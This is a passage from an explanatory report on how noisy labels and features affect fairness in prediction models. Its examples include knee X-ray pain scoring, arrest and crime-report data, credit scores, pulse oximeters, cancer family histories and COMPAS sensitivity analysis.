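The standard grade accounts for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's score accounts for 43 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 33 to 56 per cent. The network did nearly as well when the team reduced its scores to five levels, so its advantage does not come from a finer scale. At clinics that had contributed no training data, the network's score accounted for less of the gap, 31 per cent on average, compared with 7 per cent for the grade.

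The features that radiologists already record, such as bony growths and narrowing of the joint, explain 73 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. The team could not identify what explains the rest.

The difference could affect who gets a knee replacement, because patients with worse grades are more likely to have surgery. The team simulated a rule that considers a knee for surgery if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray shows severe damage. Among Black patients' knees, 11 per cent qualified with the standard grade and 22 per cent with the network's score. Surgeons don't follow such a simple rule in practice, and the study did not test whether the extra patients would benefit from surgery.

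*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022), a philosophical paper, uses the knee X-ray study as its main example because the researchers built the model specifically to remedy a disparity. Their model exposed a weakness in the measure that doctors rely on, unlike the model in the hospital case, which learned from a biased label.

### Whether reported pain is the better measure

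The best label depends on what the decision is meant to achieve. If the aim is to relieve suffering, patients' own reports of pain are close to what the label should measure. For this reason, *Chronic Pain Identification Through Electronic Records (C-PICTURE)*, a plan for finding people with chronic pain in Scottish medical records, checks its results against patients' reports, which it calls "arguably the most accurate representation of lived experience".

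Patients' pain reports are less reliable for a surgeon who wants to know how much of the pain a new joint would remove. *Psychosocial and demographic factors influencing pain scores of patients with knee osteoarthritis* (2018) found that patients' circumstances significantly affect the pain they report. For example, uninsured patients reported more pain. The paper suggests that low income and a feeling of helplessness may be among the reasons. If such circumstances are more common among Black patients, their reports are biased upwards as a measure of knee damage.

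Using only the X-ray as input protects against much of this. Stress isn't visible on a knee X-ray, so the network usually can't learn its effect on pain. But if X-rays reveal a patient's race, the network could learn that effect indirectly. It would then predict somewhat more pain for every Black patient, and the extra pain would seem to be explained by damage in the knee.

The team checked for this by adjusting for race, income and education. Each extra point of predicted pain was associated with 0.94 more points of reported pain before the adjustment and 0.83 after it. So the network had learned much more than group membership, though it might have learned some of that too.

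In a more convincing test, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned from those patients' reports that they have more pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. That fifth probably does come from the knee. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade. The further improvement may come from kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, or partly from race itself.

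More than half of the gap remains unexplained, but this isn't evidence that the rest of the pain starts outside the knee. The network accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10 per cent for the grade, so it may have missed other damage in the knee.

### Arrests in place of offences

Risk scores in American courts use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate how the two are related. Police have wide discretion over drug and traffic offences, and there is good evidence that they arrest minorities more readily for these. Many researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

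Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested whether arrests for violent crimes are a fair proxy for offending. They compared arrests with incident reports that police agencies in 16 American states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. The reports cover crimes known to the police, whether or not anyone was arrested, and give the race of the victim and the offender. They kept about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows the share of these incidents that led to an arrest.

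| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

By this measure, arrest records miss a larger share of the robberies and assaults committed by Black offenders than of those committed by White offenders. A model trained on these records would therefore understate Black offenders' risk relative to White offenders', which is the opposite of what most critics of these tools expect.

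Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Black people made up 89 per cent of the offenders in Memphis and 57 per cent in and around Nashville. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But half of the Tennessee cases with a Black offender happened in Memphis, compared with 5 per cent of those with a White offender. This difference helped to produce a statewide gap of 20 percentage points. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

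Fogliato and colleagues offer two main explanations. Police may put less effort into cases of less serious violence when the victims are Black, or people in places with a history of heavy policing may be less willing to help the police. Differences in how agencies record crime could also contribute.

When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the remaining differences by race were mostly small and varied with the sample. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested when the victim was White, but for rape and simple assault they seemed less likely to be arrested when the victim was Black. A single correction for race would therefore not fit all these cases.

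Differences in arrest rates between places can alone distort a risk score badly. Suppose two people each commit three simple assaults after release, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, and each assault carries the local chance of arrest. The person in Nashville has a 90 per cent chance of at least one new arrest, and the person in Memphis has a 59 per cent chance. A model trained on both cities would give lower risk scores to people like the one in Memphis. A model that predicts arrest for any violent crime may similarly underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because arrests for rape are rare.

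The researchers advise against using their figures to correct a risk score. The reports don't identify offenders, so they don't show how often each person offends. Some people commit more than 100 crimes a year, with little chance of arrest for each one. The measure of criminal history also counts arrests, so it has the same errors as the label.

### Crimes that victims do not report

Police forces also use models to predict where crime will happen. After critics showed that models trained on drug arrests would send officers back to the same minority neighbourhoods, some developers replied that they used victims' reports instead. Victims and witnesses make about 80 per cent of crime reports, and police at the scene about 6 per cent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). But the data still omit crimes that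 nobody reports and complaints that police don't record. The paper cites research in Kensington, where police tended to reject complaints from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines this effect in Bogotá. The city's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across 19 districts.

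The study uses simulated crimes to test what real reporting rates could do, and does not observe real patrols. The researchers generated about six years of crime to match each district's survey figures, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol, a leading commercial product, on either all the crimes or only the reported ones. Each day the model chose the 50 cells with the most predicted crime, each one square kilometre, which together covered about 6 per cent of the city.

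| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported the crime | Lowest true crime level in a chosen cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |

The last column gives expected crimes per cell per day, on the simulation's reduced scale. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model would choose it. The model chose 20 per cent as many cells as it should have in Usaquén and 126 per cent as many in Kennedy. This is because, according to the survey, a larger share of residents were victims in Usaquén than in Kennedy, but a smaller share reported a crime. Multiplying the first two columns gives about 2.3 per cent reporting in Usaquén and 3.6 per cent in Kennedy.

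Akpinar and colleagues tested the obvious correction, which is to divide each prediction by the district's reporting rate. It selected about the right number of cells in most districts, but often the wrong ones. Dividing by the rate corrects the average undercount but not the random variation in reporting. Suppose 20 crimes happen in a cell and each victim decides independently whether to report. The corrected estimate averages 20 in every district, but its standard deviation is 11.6 where 13 per cent of victims report and 6.4 where 33 per cent do. A quiet cell is therefore more likely to look dangerous by chance where fewer victims report. Better estimates would need a reporting rate for every cell, which no survey could realistically provide.

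Even a good correction helps only if the people who use it accept it. In an experiment, police officers saw crime reports and reporting rates and had to predict which neighbourhood had more crime. Their accuracy fell by 36 percentage points when they needed to adjust for the reporting rates. An algorithm that made the adjustment for them did not improve their predictions, because officers who ignored reporting rates overrode its advice.

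The errors in Bogotá did not consistently harm poorer districts. Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts, had the lowest reporting rate. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, had a rate of 17 per cent, also below the average of 23 per cent. Kennedy, which would get too many patrols, is mainly working class. Other cities could have a clearer pattern.

Some studies have found little bias, or bias in an unexpected direction. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports a field trial in Pittsburgh, cites an earlier experiment that found no significant difference in arrest rates by racial or ethnic group between areas with predictive policing and control areas. This suggests that the software does not make arrests more unequal than they already were, but the comparison cannot detect bias in the crime records that affects both sets of areas. Arrests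 can also be a poor guide to who gets extra patrols, since officers in Pittsburgh made 4 arrests in 20,000 patrols.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime records from Baltimore and found that the systems tended to draw officers towards White neighbourhoods. But the simulation treated the records as if they included every crime, and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. So it shows that the direction of the bias can vary between cities, but not how unequal reporting would affect the results in Baltimore.

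### Errors in the second measure

The second measure has errors too, and a field study is convincing only if those errors could not have produced the gap. The health study does well on this test. Its count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses, and people who see a doctor less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Suppose the records miss 10 per cent of White patients' conditions and 20 per cent of Black patients'. The true averages at the 97th percentile would then be 4.2 and 6.0, so the gap would be 1.8 conditions instead of 1.0. The gap would disappear only if the records overstated Black patients' conditions by 26 per cent relative to White patients', which the blood tests and blood pressure readings make unlikely. Statisticians have also reanalysed health data of this kind by treating health as a hidden variable that several measures capture imperfectly.

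The gap in arrest rates is much less certain, because the police never hear about most violent crime. In 2019, American victims reported about two in five violent incidents. According to research that Akpinar and colleagues cite, the police learned of 44 per cent of assaults in which both people were Black, and 25 to 33 per cent of assaults between other racial pairs. Multiplying these rates by the arrest rates for simple assault gives a rough estimate for all assaults, reported or not. About 19 per cent of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims would lead to an arrest, compared with 14 to 19 per cent of assaults by White offenders. The estimate is imprecise because its figures come from different sources, but it shows that unequal reporting could cancel the gap of 14 percentage points or reverse it. It is also consistent with national surveys of victims, in which the racial mix of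 violent offenders roughly matches that of the people police arrest. There could still be large differences between places and types of crime.

Surveys also have gaps. The Bogotá survey recorded where victims lived, which may not be where the crime happened, and the American survey is too small to give reporting rates for single cities. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a method for places without a suitable survey. It groups areas with similar crime records and flags any area whose reporting pattern differs from the rest of its group. The paper does not present this as an estimate of missing crime. If people in all the similar areas under-report to the same extent, the method will flag none of them.

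## Field studies of noisier features: credit files, pulse oximeters and family histories

Researchers can check features against a better measure, as they do with labels. In theory, predictions are worse for a group when a feature is noisier for that group. Most of the experiments so far tested this by adding noise to the data. Studies of credit files, oxygen readings and patients' family histories test it on errors already in the records.

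### Credit scores and default

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, asked whether VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, predicts default equally well for everyone. They used credit reports on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They inferred from names and addresses who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and counted the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

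A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at mortgage applicants' other debts. More than 90 per cent of applicants had at least one other loan or credit card, and the researchers counted an applicant as having defaulted if they fell 90 days behind on any of these debts within two years. Among approved applicants, this measure was closely related to default on the mortgage itself.

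The score's AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes. By R², another measure of fit, the gaps were 18 and 16 per cent. Taking the same number of points off everyone in a group would not produce these gaps, because AUC depends only on how the score ranks people within the group.

Among minority and low-income applicants, default rates also rose less steeply as scores fell, as the shrinkage formula predicts for a noisier measure. Blattner and Nelson showed in simulations that if groups differ in their true risk, noise alone can cause the same score to correspond to different default rates in each group. People often take this pattern as a sign of a shift.

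### Why changing the model did little

To find out whether the fault lay in the scoring model or in the credit files, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants, with up to 219 facts from each person's file. One possible fault in the model is that it uses a single formula for groups that need different ones, because American law forbids lenders to use race in a credit score. Another is that the formula mostly fits the majority, since only 23 per cent of these applicants belonged to a minority.

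They tested the first possibility by training a separate model for each group, and the second by reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally. Neither step changed the gap much, either in a simple regression or in more flexible machine learning models. The separate models relied on similar facts in similar ways, so the single model had been about right for both groups. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the gap came from noise, not from the model's bias or variance.

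The files themselves were less informative, as the score's AUC for different kinds of file shows:

| Credit file | AUC of the score | Who has such files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 accounts | 0.72 | Minority applicants about twice as often as others |
| 10 to 14 accounts | 0.85 | |
| A past default of 90 days or more | 0.72 | Minority applicants about twice as often as others |
| No past default | 0.82 | |

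Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' credit files into nine types, based on each file's thickness, whether it included a mortgage, and any past defaults. Disadvantaged applicants more often had less informative files, and this accounted for 46 to 53 per cent of the gap in AUC.

That figure overstates how much of the gap comes from missing data. A thin file lacks information that a lender could in principle collect. A past default is usually recorded correctly, but the lender still doesn't know whether the person will default again, and filling in the rest of the file might not resolve that.

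Most of the remaining gap was among people with clean files, whose first default was harder to predict if they were poor or from a minority. The gap did not shrink when the researchers added records from a bureau that covers payday loans, which these applicants might use more and which lenders often don't report to the main credit bureaus. The researchers also suggest that these applicants have less stable incomes, so more of their defaults follow from events after the application. If so, some of the gap would persist even with perfect files, like the gap between students with and without jobs in the college example.

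### What equal precision would do to approvals

A lower AUC does not by itself measure noise, because a score also ranks people less well when their true risks are more alike. Blattner and Nelson found that true risk did vary less among minority and low-income applicants. To separate this from noise, they built a model of a lender who sees two signals about each applicant, the credit score s₁ and everything else s₂, such as home equity and existing debts. The lender's best estimate of an applicant's quality as a borrower is

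x = (h₀μ + h₁s₁ + h₂s₂) / (h₀ + h₁ + h₂).

Here μ is the average for the applicant's group, h₁ and h₂ are the precisions (1 divided by the variance) of the two signals, and h₀ is the precision of the group average as an estimate for any one member. This is the shrinkage formula with a second signal added. The lender approves everyone whose estimate is above a threshold.

To estimate the precisions, the researchers needed to compare borderline borrowers, the riskiest ones approved, with average ones. If lenders had almost no information, the two would default at nearly the same rate. American regulators regularly examine banks' lending in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The default rate on these extra loans shows how risky borderline applicants are. Within each group, borderline borrowers defaulted 1 to 6 percentage points more often than average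 borrowers.

According to the model, the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores, so the minority applicants' scores had about a fifth of the precision. Lenders approved about 35 per cent of minority applicants and more than 50 per cent of others.

Blattner and Nelson then simulated giving minority applicants scores as precise as everyone else's. Their approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of the gain came from creditworthy applicants whom lenders had rejected because of noise. Low-income applicants also started with an approval rate of about 35 per cent, but equal precision raised it by only 0.8 points. One reason is that more precise scores also identified some applicants whom lenders had approved by mistake. Equal precision therefore roughly halved the approval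 gap only for minorities, although the paper's abstract says it would roughly halve disparities for "disadvantaged groups".

These are predictions from a model that assumes normal distributions and perfect competition between lenders, and nobody has tested them by making the scores more precise. The estimates for low-income applicants are also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to them. The AUC gaps do not depend on any of these assumptions.

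The noise may also sustain itself. Someone who is refused a mortgage can't build a record of paying one, so their credit file stays thin and the next lender has as little information as the last.

### Pulse oximeters and hidden low oxygen

Doctors routinely use a pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger, to estimate how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying. The device shines red and infrared light through the finger. How much of each the blood absorbs depends on its oxygen level, so the device calculates that level from the ratio of red to infrared light absorbed. Skin pigment also absorbs light. Testing blood drawn from an artery gives a much better measurement but is slower and more invasive.

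Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared the two in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). They counted how often hospital patients on extra oxygen had an arterial sample below 88 per cent when their oximeter read between 92 and 96 per cent, which doctors call occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen. The table combines the patient numbers in Physician's Weekly (2021) with the rates in a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020).

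| Hospitals | Black patients, White patients | Hidden low oxygen: Black, White |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 276, 1,333 | 12%, 4% |
| Several other centres | 1,050, 7,342 | 17%, 6% |

Missing a low oxygen level can change a patient's treatment. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, describes how a hospital might send a Black patient home with an oximeter reading of 92 per cent although the true level is dangerously low. Doctors also use a cut-off of 88 per cent to decide whether someone with chronic lung disease needs oxygen at home.

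Sjoding and colleagues used existing hospital records, which leaves some doubt about the cause. They compared patients with similar readings, so if Black patients on oxygen had low blood oxygen more often, more of them would have hidden low oxygen at a given reading even if the device were equally accurate for everyone. Race is also only a rough guide to skin tone.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They recruited 903 patients in English intensive care units and measured their skin tone with an optical instrument. They tested five models of oximeter that the health service had given covid patients to use at home, taking each reading immediately before an arterial sample. The study compares patients who truly had low oxygen, so a difference in how common low oxygen is cannot explain the result.

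On average, the pulse oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. The health service had told home users to seek medical help at a reading of 94 per cent or below. Among patients whose true oxygen level was 92 per cent or less, the share with a reading above 94 ranged from 7.6 to 62.2 per cent for darker skin, depending on the device, and from 1.2 to 26.9 per cent for lighter skin. All the patients were critically ill and on ventilators, so the rates for people at home could be quite different.

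Other studies disagree about the size of the problem. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, which examined one device at one hospital, found no clinically significant difference by skin colour. A systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024), concluded that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients than in White patients, and that rates in other groups, including Asian and Latino patients, are probably in between. It found the evidence on how this affects patients' health too limited for a firm conclusion, though patients with hidden low oxygen consistently did worse than those without it.

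### Shift and noise in the readings

An average error of about one point can cause this many missed cases because most readings lie close to the cut-off. Suppose a device's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and it raises an alarm at 94 per cent or below. The table shows what happens if the device starts to read 1 point too high, or if its errors become more spread out.

| Device | Misses a patient at 91% | False alarm for a patient at 96% |
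|---|---|---|
| Correct on average, errors of 2 points | 7% | 16% |
| Reads 1 point too high | 16% | 7% |
| Correct on average, errors of 3 points | 16% | 25% |

A shift increases missed cases and reduces false alarms, whereas extra noise increases both. Martin and colleagues found fewer false alarms in patients with darker skin, so the shift must matter more than any extra noise in their data. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, found both a larger average error and less precise readings in Black patients. As a result, even when a recent reading had agreed with an arterial sample, the next normal reading was less reliable if the patient was Black.

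What a hospital can do depends on whether the oximeter's error is a shift or noise. A hospital that measured skin tone reliably could correct a shift by using a higher alarm threshold for patients with darker skin. A higher threshold would also catch more of the cases hidden by noise, but only by adding false alarms.

### Models that take the reading as an input

Many hospital models use oxygen readings to predict which patients will deteriorate. If a reading overstates a patient's oxygen, the model will tend to rate that patient as healthier than they are. Leaving race out of the model does not remove the problem, because the error is in the reading.

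Models can also partly infer a patient's race from pulse oximeter readings. *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) trained models to predict ethnicity from oxygen levels, heart rate and breathing rate. The AUC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with arterial measurements. Because the arterial figure is also above 0.5, some of the information must come from differences between the patients, but the device seems to add a good deal more. A model could therefore learn to treat the groups differently even without race as an input, which could help or harm depending on the label. The study tested only predictions of ethnicity, so it doesn't show how much the oximeter's error harms predictions of illness.

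### The state of regulation

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the sale of medical oximeters, published draft guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft recommends testing each new device on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three bands of skin tone, and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial readings. It also recommends measuring skin colour with an instrument as well as by eye. The aim is to show "non-disparate performance" across skin tones.

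The FDA's draft oximeter guidance is still not final, and even the final version would not be binding. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the guidance only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the agency will do it if it has the resources.

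A device could also pass the proposed test and still do badly in hospitals. Healthy volunteers usually have good circulation, and the FDA's advisers said in 2022 that poor circulation explains some of the difference in accuracy between groups. The draft allows manufacturers, in some cases, to use data from ordinary care to check a device already on the market.

### Family histories of cancer

Doctors often ask patients whether a close relative has had cancer, because patients with a family history may need earlier screening. But a record of "no family history" may mean that no relative had cancer, that the patient didn't know, or that nobody asked. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied how this ambiguity affects predictions of colorectal cancer. They used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, most of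 whom had joined a research study through community health centres in the American South.

| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history of colorectal cancer | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within 10 years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for a reported family history | 0.98 | 1.74 |

Among White participants of the same age, those who reported a family history had 74 per cent higher odds of cancer than those who did not. Among Black participants, a reported family history did not predict cancer, although the uncertainty range for the age-adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.72 to 1.29.

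Zink and colleagues then compared two models that both also used factors such as age, sex, smoking and past screening. The first ignored race and gave a family history an odds ratio of 1.26 for everyone, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black ones. The second included race and estimated a separate odds ratio for a family history in each group, 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black ones. It also estimated that, among participants who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White ones.

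The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and including race largely corrected both errors. Including race barely improved the model's ability to distinguish Black participants who would get cancer from those who would not (the AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611), but it changed who would count as high-risk. Black people made up 69.1 per cent of the whole sample, and their share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent.

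Zink and colleagues consider under-reporting an important cause of these results, but it can't explain them by itself if relatives' cancers go unreported at random. Suppose 15 per cent of Black participants really had a family history, which would mean the records missed three in five of them. Fewer than 10 per cent of the people recorded as having no family history would then have one, which would raise that group's average risk by about 7 per cent. The odds ratio would fall from 1.74 to about 1.6, still well above the highest plausible figure for Black participants. Something else must weaken the link too. Some people may have reported the wrong kind of cancer, or those who knew least about their relatives' health may have had a higher risk for other reasons. Family history remained more predictive for White participants when the researchers adjusted for education, income and insurance,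 and when they treated "don't know" as a separate answer.

The change in who counts as high-risk also has little to do with the quality of family histories. Only 6.7 per cent of participants reported a family history, and giving it less weight for Black participants lowers their predicted risk. The increase in the Black share of the high-risk group must therefore come from the higher estimate for Black participants in general. Random under-reporting at the level in the example would account for about 7 of the 38 per cent. Zink and colleagues mention unequal screening, access to care and environmental factors as likely causes of the rest.

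### The movement to remove race from clinical tools

These results came out while American medicine was removing race from such tools. The best-known case is the formula that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), the formula raised Black patients' results by about 16 per cent, on the conjecture that they had more muscle and therefore more creatinine. An estimate of 55, below the usual cut-off of 60 for kidney disease, became about 64. The correction made some patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnoses and access to transplants.

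Several developments since then have gone in the same direction:

- New York City's health department ran a coalition with health care institutions to end the use of harmful race-based algorithms. Its first phase lasted from 2021 to 2023, and the NYC Health Department judged the model promising.
- An international guideline on kidney disease said in 2024 that formulas for kidney function should not include race, as Pharmacy Times (2026) reports.
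- Equations for heart disease risk that leave out race, called PREVENT, became the rule in March 2026, according to a doctor's essay, Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026).

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reported that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools.

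Supporters of removal argue that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology. They say a tool that uses race judges patients partly by their group's average, and may encourage doctors to see social disadvantage as biological. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) describes these concerns and the opposing one, that leaving race out could make predictions less accurate, especially for minority patients. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) takes a middle position. Its toolkit says a "race-conscious" approach does not mean removing race everywhere, and recommends using the most relevant social and clinical factors.

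Data quality is a reason to keep race in a model that does not depend on biology. Zink and colleagues' model would be useful even if Black and White patients had identical bodies, as long as the same answer in a medical record meant different things for the two groups. They accept that many existing race adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and they do not defend the kidney correction. But they argue that removing race can also do harm. In their data, removing it would have reduced the number of Black patients recommended for screening.

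The effect of including race depends heavily on the label. Zink and colleagues predicted diagnosed cancer, and repeated the analysis with other definitions of the outcome in case some cancers had gone unrecorded. Had they predicted medical costs, as the hospital algorithm did, including race would have lowered Black patients' scores. Including race can therefore correct for a poor feature when the label is sound, but it can also reproduce the bias in a poor label. This is why Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' advice to leave some features out does not conflict with these results. A hospital may have both problems, and it has to judge which is worse before deciding whether to include race.

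### Better instruments, more data and group-specific prediction

A better instrument reduces error at its source, and some existing instruments are already much better than others. In the English study, the best oximeter missed 7.6 per cent of low readings on darker skin, while the worst missed 26.9 per cent on lighter skin. Choosing a better oximeter could therefore help patients with darker skin more than removing the effect of skin tone from a bad one. Some of this difference may come from devices that read low for everyone, which would also cause more false alarms. Medtronic, which makes Nellcor oximeters, has announced FDA clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones, but this is the company's own description, not evidence from patients. Measuring a second blood marker, cystatin C, can make estimates of kidney function more precise without using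 race.

Collecting more data can help when no better instrument exists. In theory, an extra feature improves predictions only if it adds information that the existing features lack. In the credit study, payday loan records did not narrow the gap in the score's accuracy. But when Blattner and Nelson simulated lenders that used the credit score alone, mistaken rejections became more unequal between groups, so the other information that lenders collect must already be helping disadvantaged applicants.

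Group-specific prediction is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs no new measurements. It barely improved credit scores, but it corrected the average predictions of cancer risk. One likely reason is that a credit file shows how much history it contains. A scoring model can give less weight to any thin file, so knowing the person's race adds little. In a medical record, a "no" for family history of cancer looks the same whether the patient asked every relative or never knew them. Race therefore helps the model estimate how reliable the answer is, but only crudely, because many Black patients know their family history well and some White patients do not.

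Researchers can also try to estimate the error for each patient with a model. *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies* (2025) used routine information such as temperature and heart rate to predict when an oximeter would overstate oxygen by at least 3 points. The model performed worse on a second set of data, so a hospital would need arterial samples from its own patients to test whether the predictions were reliable there.

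None of these adjustments recovers information that the record never contained. Including race raised the predicted risk of Black patients who reported no family history, but it couldn't show which of them had a parent with cancer. To find that out, a clinic would have to ask them again or look for their relatives' medical records.

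## Statistical analysis when the true label is never observed

Sometimes researchers can't go back and collect a better measure. A college can't re-mark exam papers it has thrown away, and a court can't count crimes that no one reported. Researchers must then rely on the existing records and their own assumptions about the errors in them.

Suppose the college's records show that 30 per cent of group A's students succeeded and 20 per cent of group B's, and it suspects that it missed some successes. If it never records a failure as a success, then

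recorded rate = true rate × detection rate,

where the detection rate is the share of true successes that the college records. Very different situations produce the same records:

| Situation | True success rate: A, B | Detection rate: A, B | Recorded rate: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 30%, 20% |
| Equal detection | 50%, 33% | 60%, 60% | 30%, 20% |
| Complete records | 30%, 20% | 100%, 100% | 30%, 20% |
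| Group B does better | 40%, 60% | 75%, 33% | 30%, 20% |

The records contain two numbers, but there are four unknowns, so the data do not identify the true rates. Records on a million more students would only make the estimates of 30 and 20 per cent more precise. Knowing more about each student doesn't help on its own, because the same equation holds among students with the same file. The true gap could be anything from 80 points in group A's favour to 70 points in group B's.

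To get any further, the college needs outside information. It could set a limit on the errors, find more indicators of the same construct, check some labels, or assume how the errors arose.

### How much error would overturn a conclusion

Sensitivity analysis means setting a limit on the errors and working out which conclusions still hold. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) applied it to the COMPAS risk score in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as high-risk. Among those with a new arrest, it rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low-risk. Defenders of the score replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about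 the same rate. Many people concluded that the error rates differed only because the two groups had different rearrest rates.

All these figures count arrests, not offences. Fogliato and colleagues ask what would follow if some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. They call these people hidden recidivists and write α for their share of all white defendants. For simplicity, they assume no false arrests and complete records for Black defendants, though most of their results extend to errors in both groups. An α of 0.12 would mean that the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

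The true error rates depend on how COMPAS rated the hidden recidivists. The table applies the paper's formulas to 1,000 white defendants, 390 of whom were arrested again, about the rate in ProPublica's data. It adds 120 hidden recidivists.

| White defendants | By the record | Hidden recidivists all rated high-risk | Rated like recorded recidivists | All rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 23% | 4% | 16% | 29% |
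| Reoffenders rated low-risk | 48% | 37% | 48% | 60% |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 59% | 94% | 77% | 59% |

The figures for Black defendants in the first two rows, 45 and 28 per cent, lie outside the range in every column. So the gaps in error rates would remain even if both groups reoffended equally often. The two gaps can't both be smaller than they appear, because the first shrinks only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23 per cent of the hidden recidivists high-risk, and the second only if it rated more than 52 per cent of them high-risk.

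The claim that COMPAS is calibrated is much more fragile. Suppose that in each of two groups, 30 per cent of people with a certain score have a new arrest, but arrests catch 60 per cent of reoffenders in one group and 40 per cent in the other. Then 50 per cent of people with that score reoffend in the first group and 75 per cent in the second. In the COMPAS data, a common regression test of calibration could fail if hidden recidivists made up 4 per cent of white defendants. At 7 per cent, it might fail whatever their scores were. A second test, which compares the groups at each of the ten score levels, would fail with only 20 hidden recidivists, fewer than 1 per cent of white defendants, if they all scored 8. Limiting how many could share a score level raised the number needed to 30.

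Missing arrests can also create an apparent bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That finding would disappear if 1,001 white offenders, or 6.9 per cent of all white reoffenders, had reoffended without being arrested. Lowering white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias would then be a mistake and would widen the racial gap in how courts treat offenders.

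These are worst cases, and Fogliato and colleagues expect real hidden recidivists to be spread across the scores. The result for 20 people also depends on a significance test, which can give a significant result even when the difference is too small to matter. The direction of the errors is uncertain too. Fogliato and colleagues assume that arrests miss more white offenders, which fits the evidence on drug crime. But in the later field study, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues found that reported robberies and assaults led to an arrest more often when the offender was white. A court would have to repeat the analysis with the hidden recidivists in the other group.

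### Assumptions that fix the detection rate

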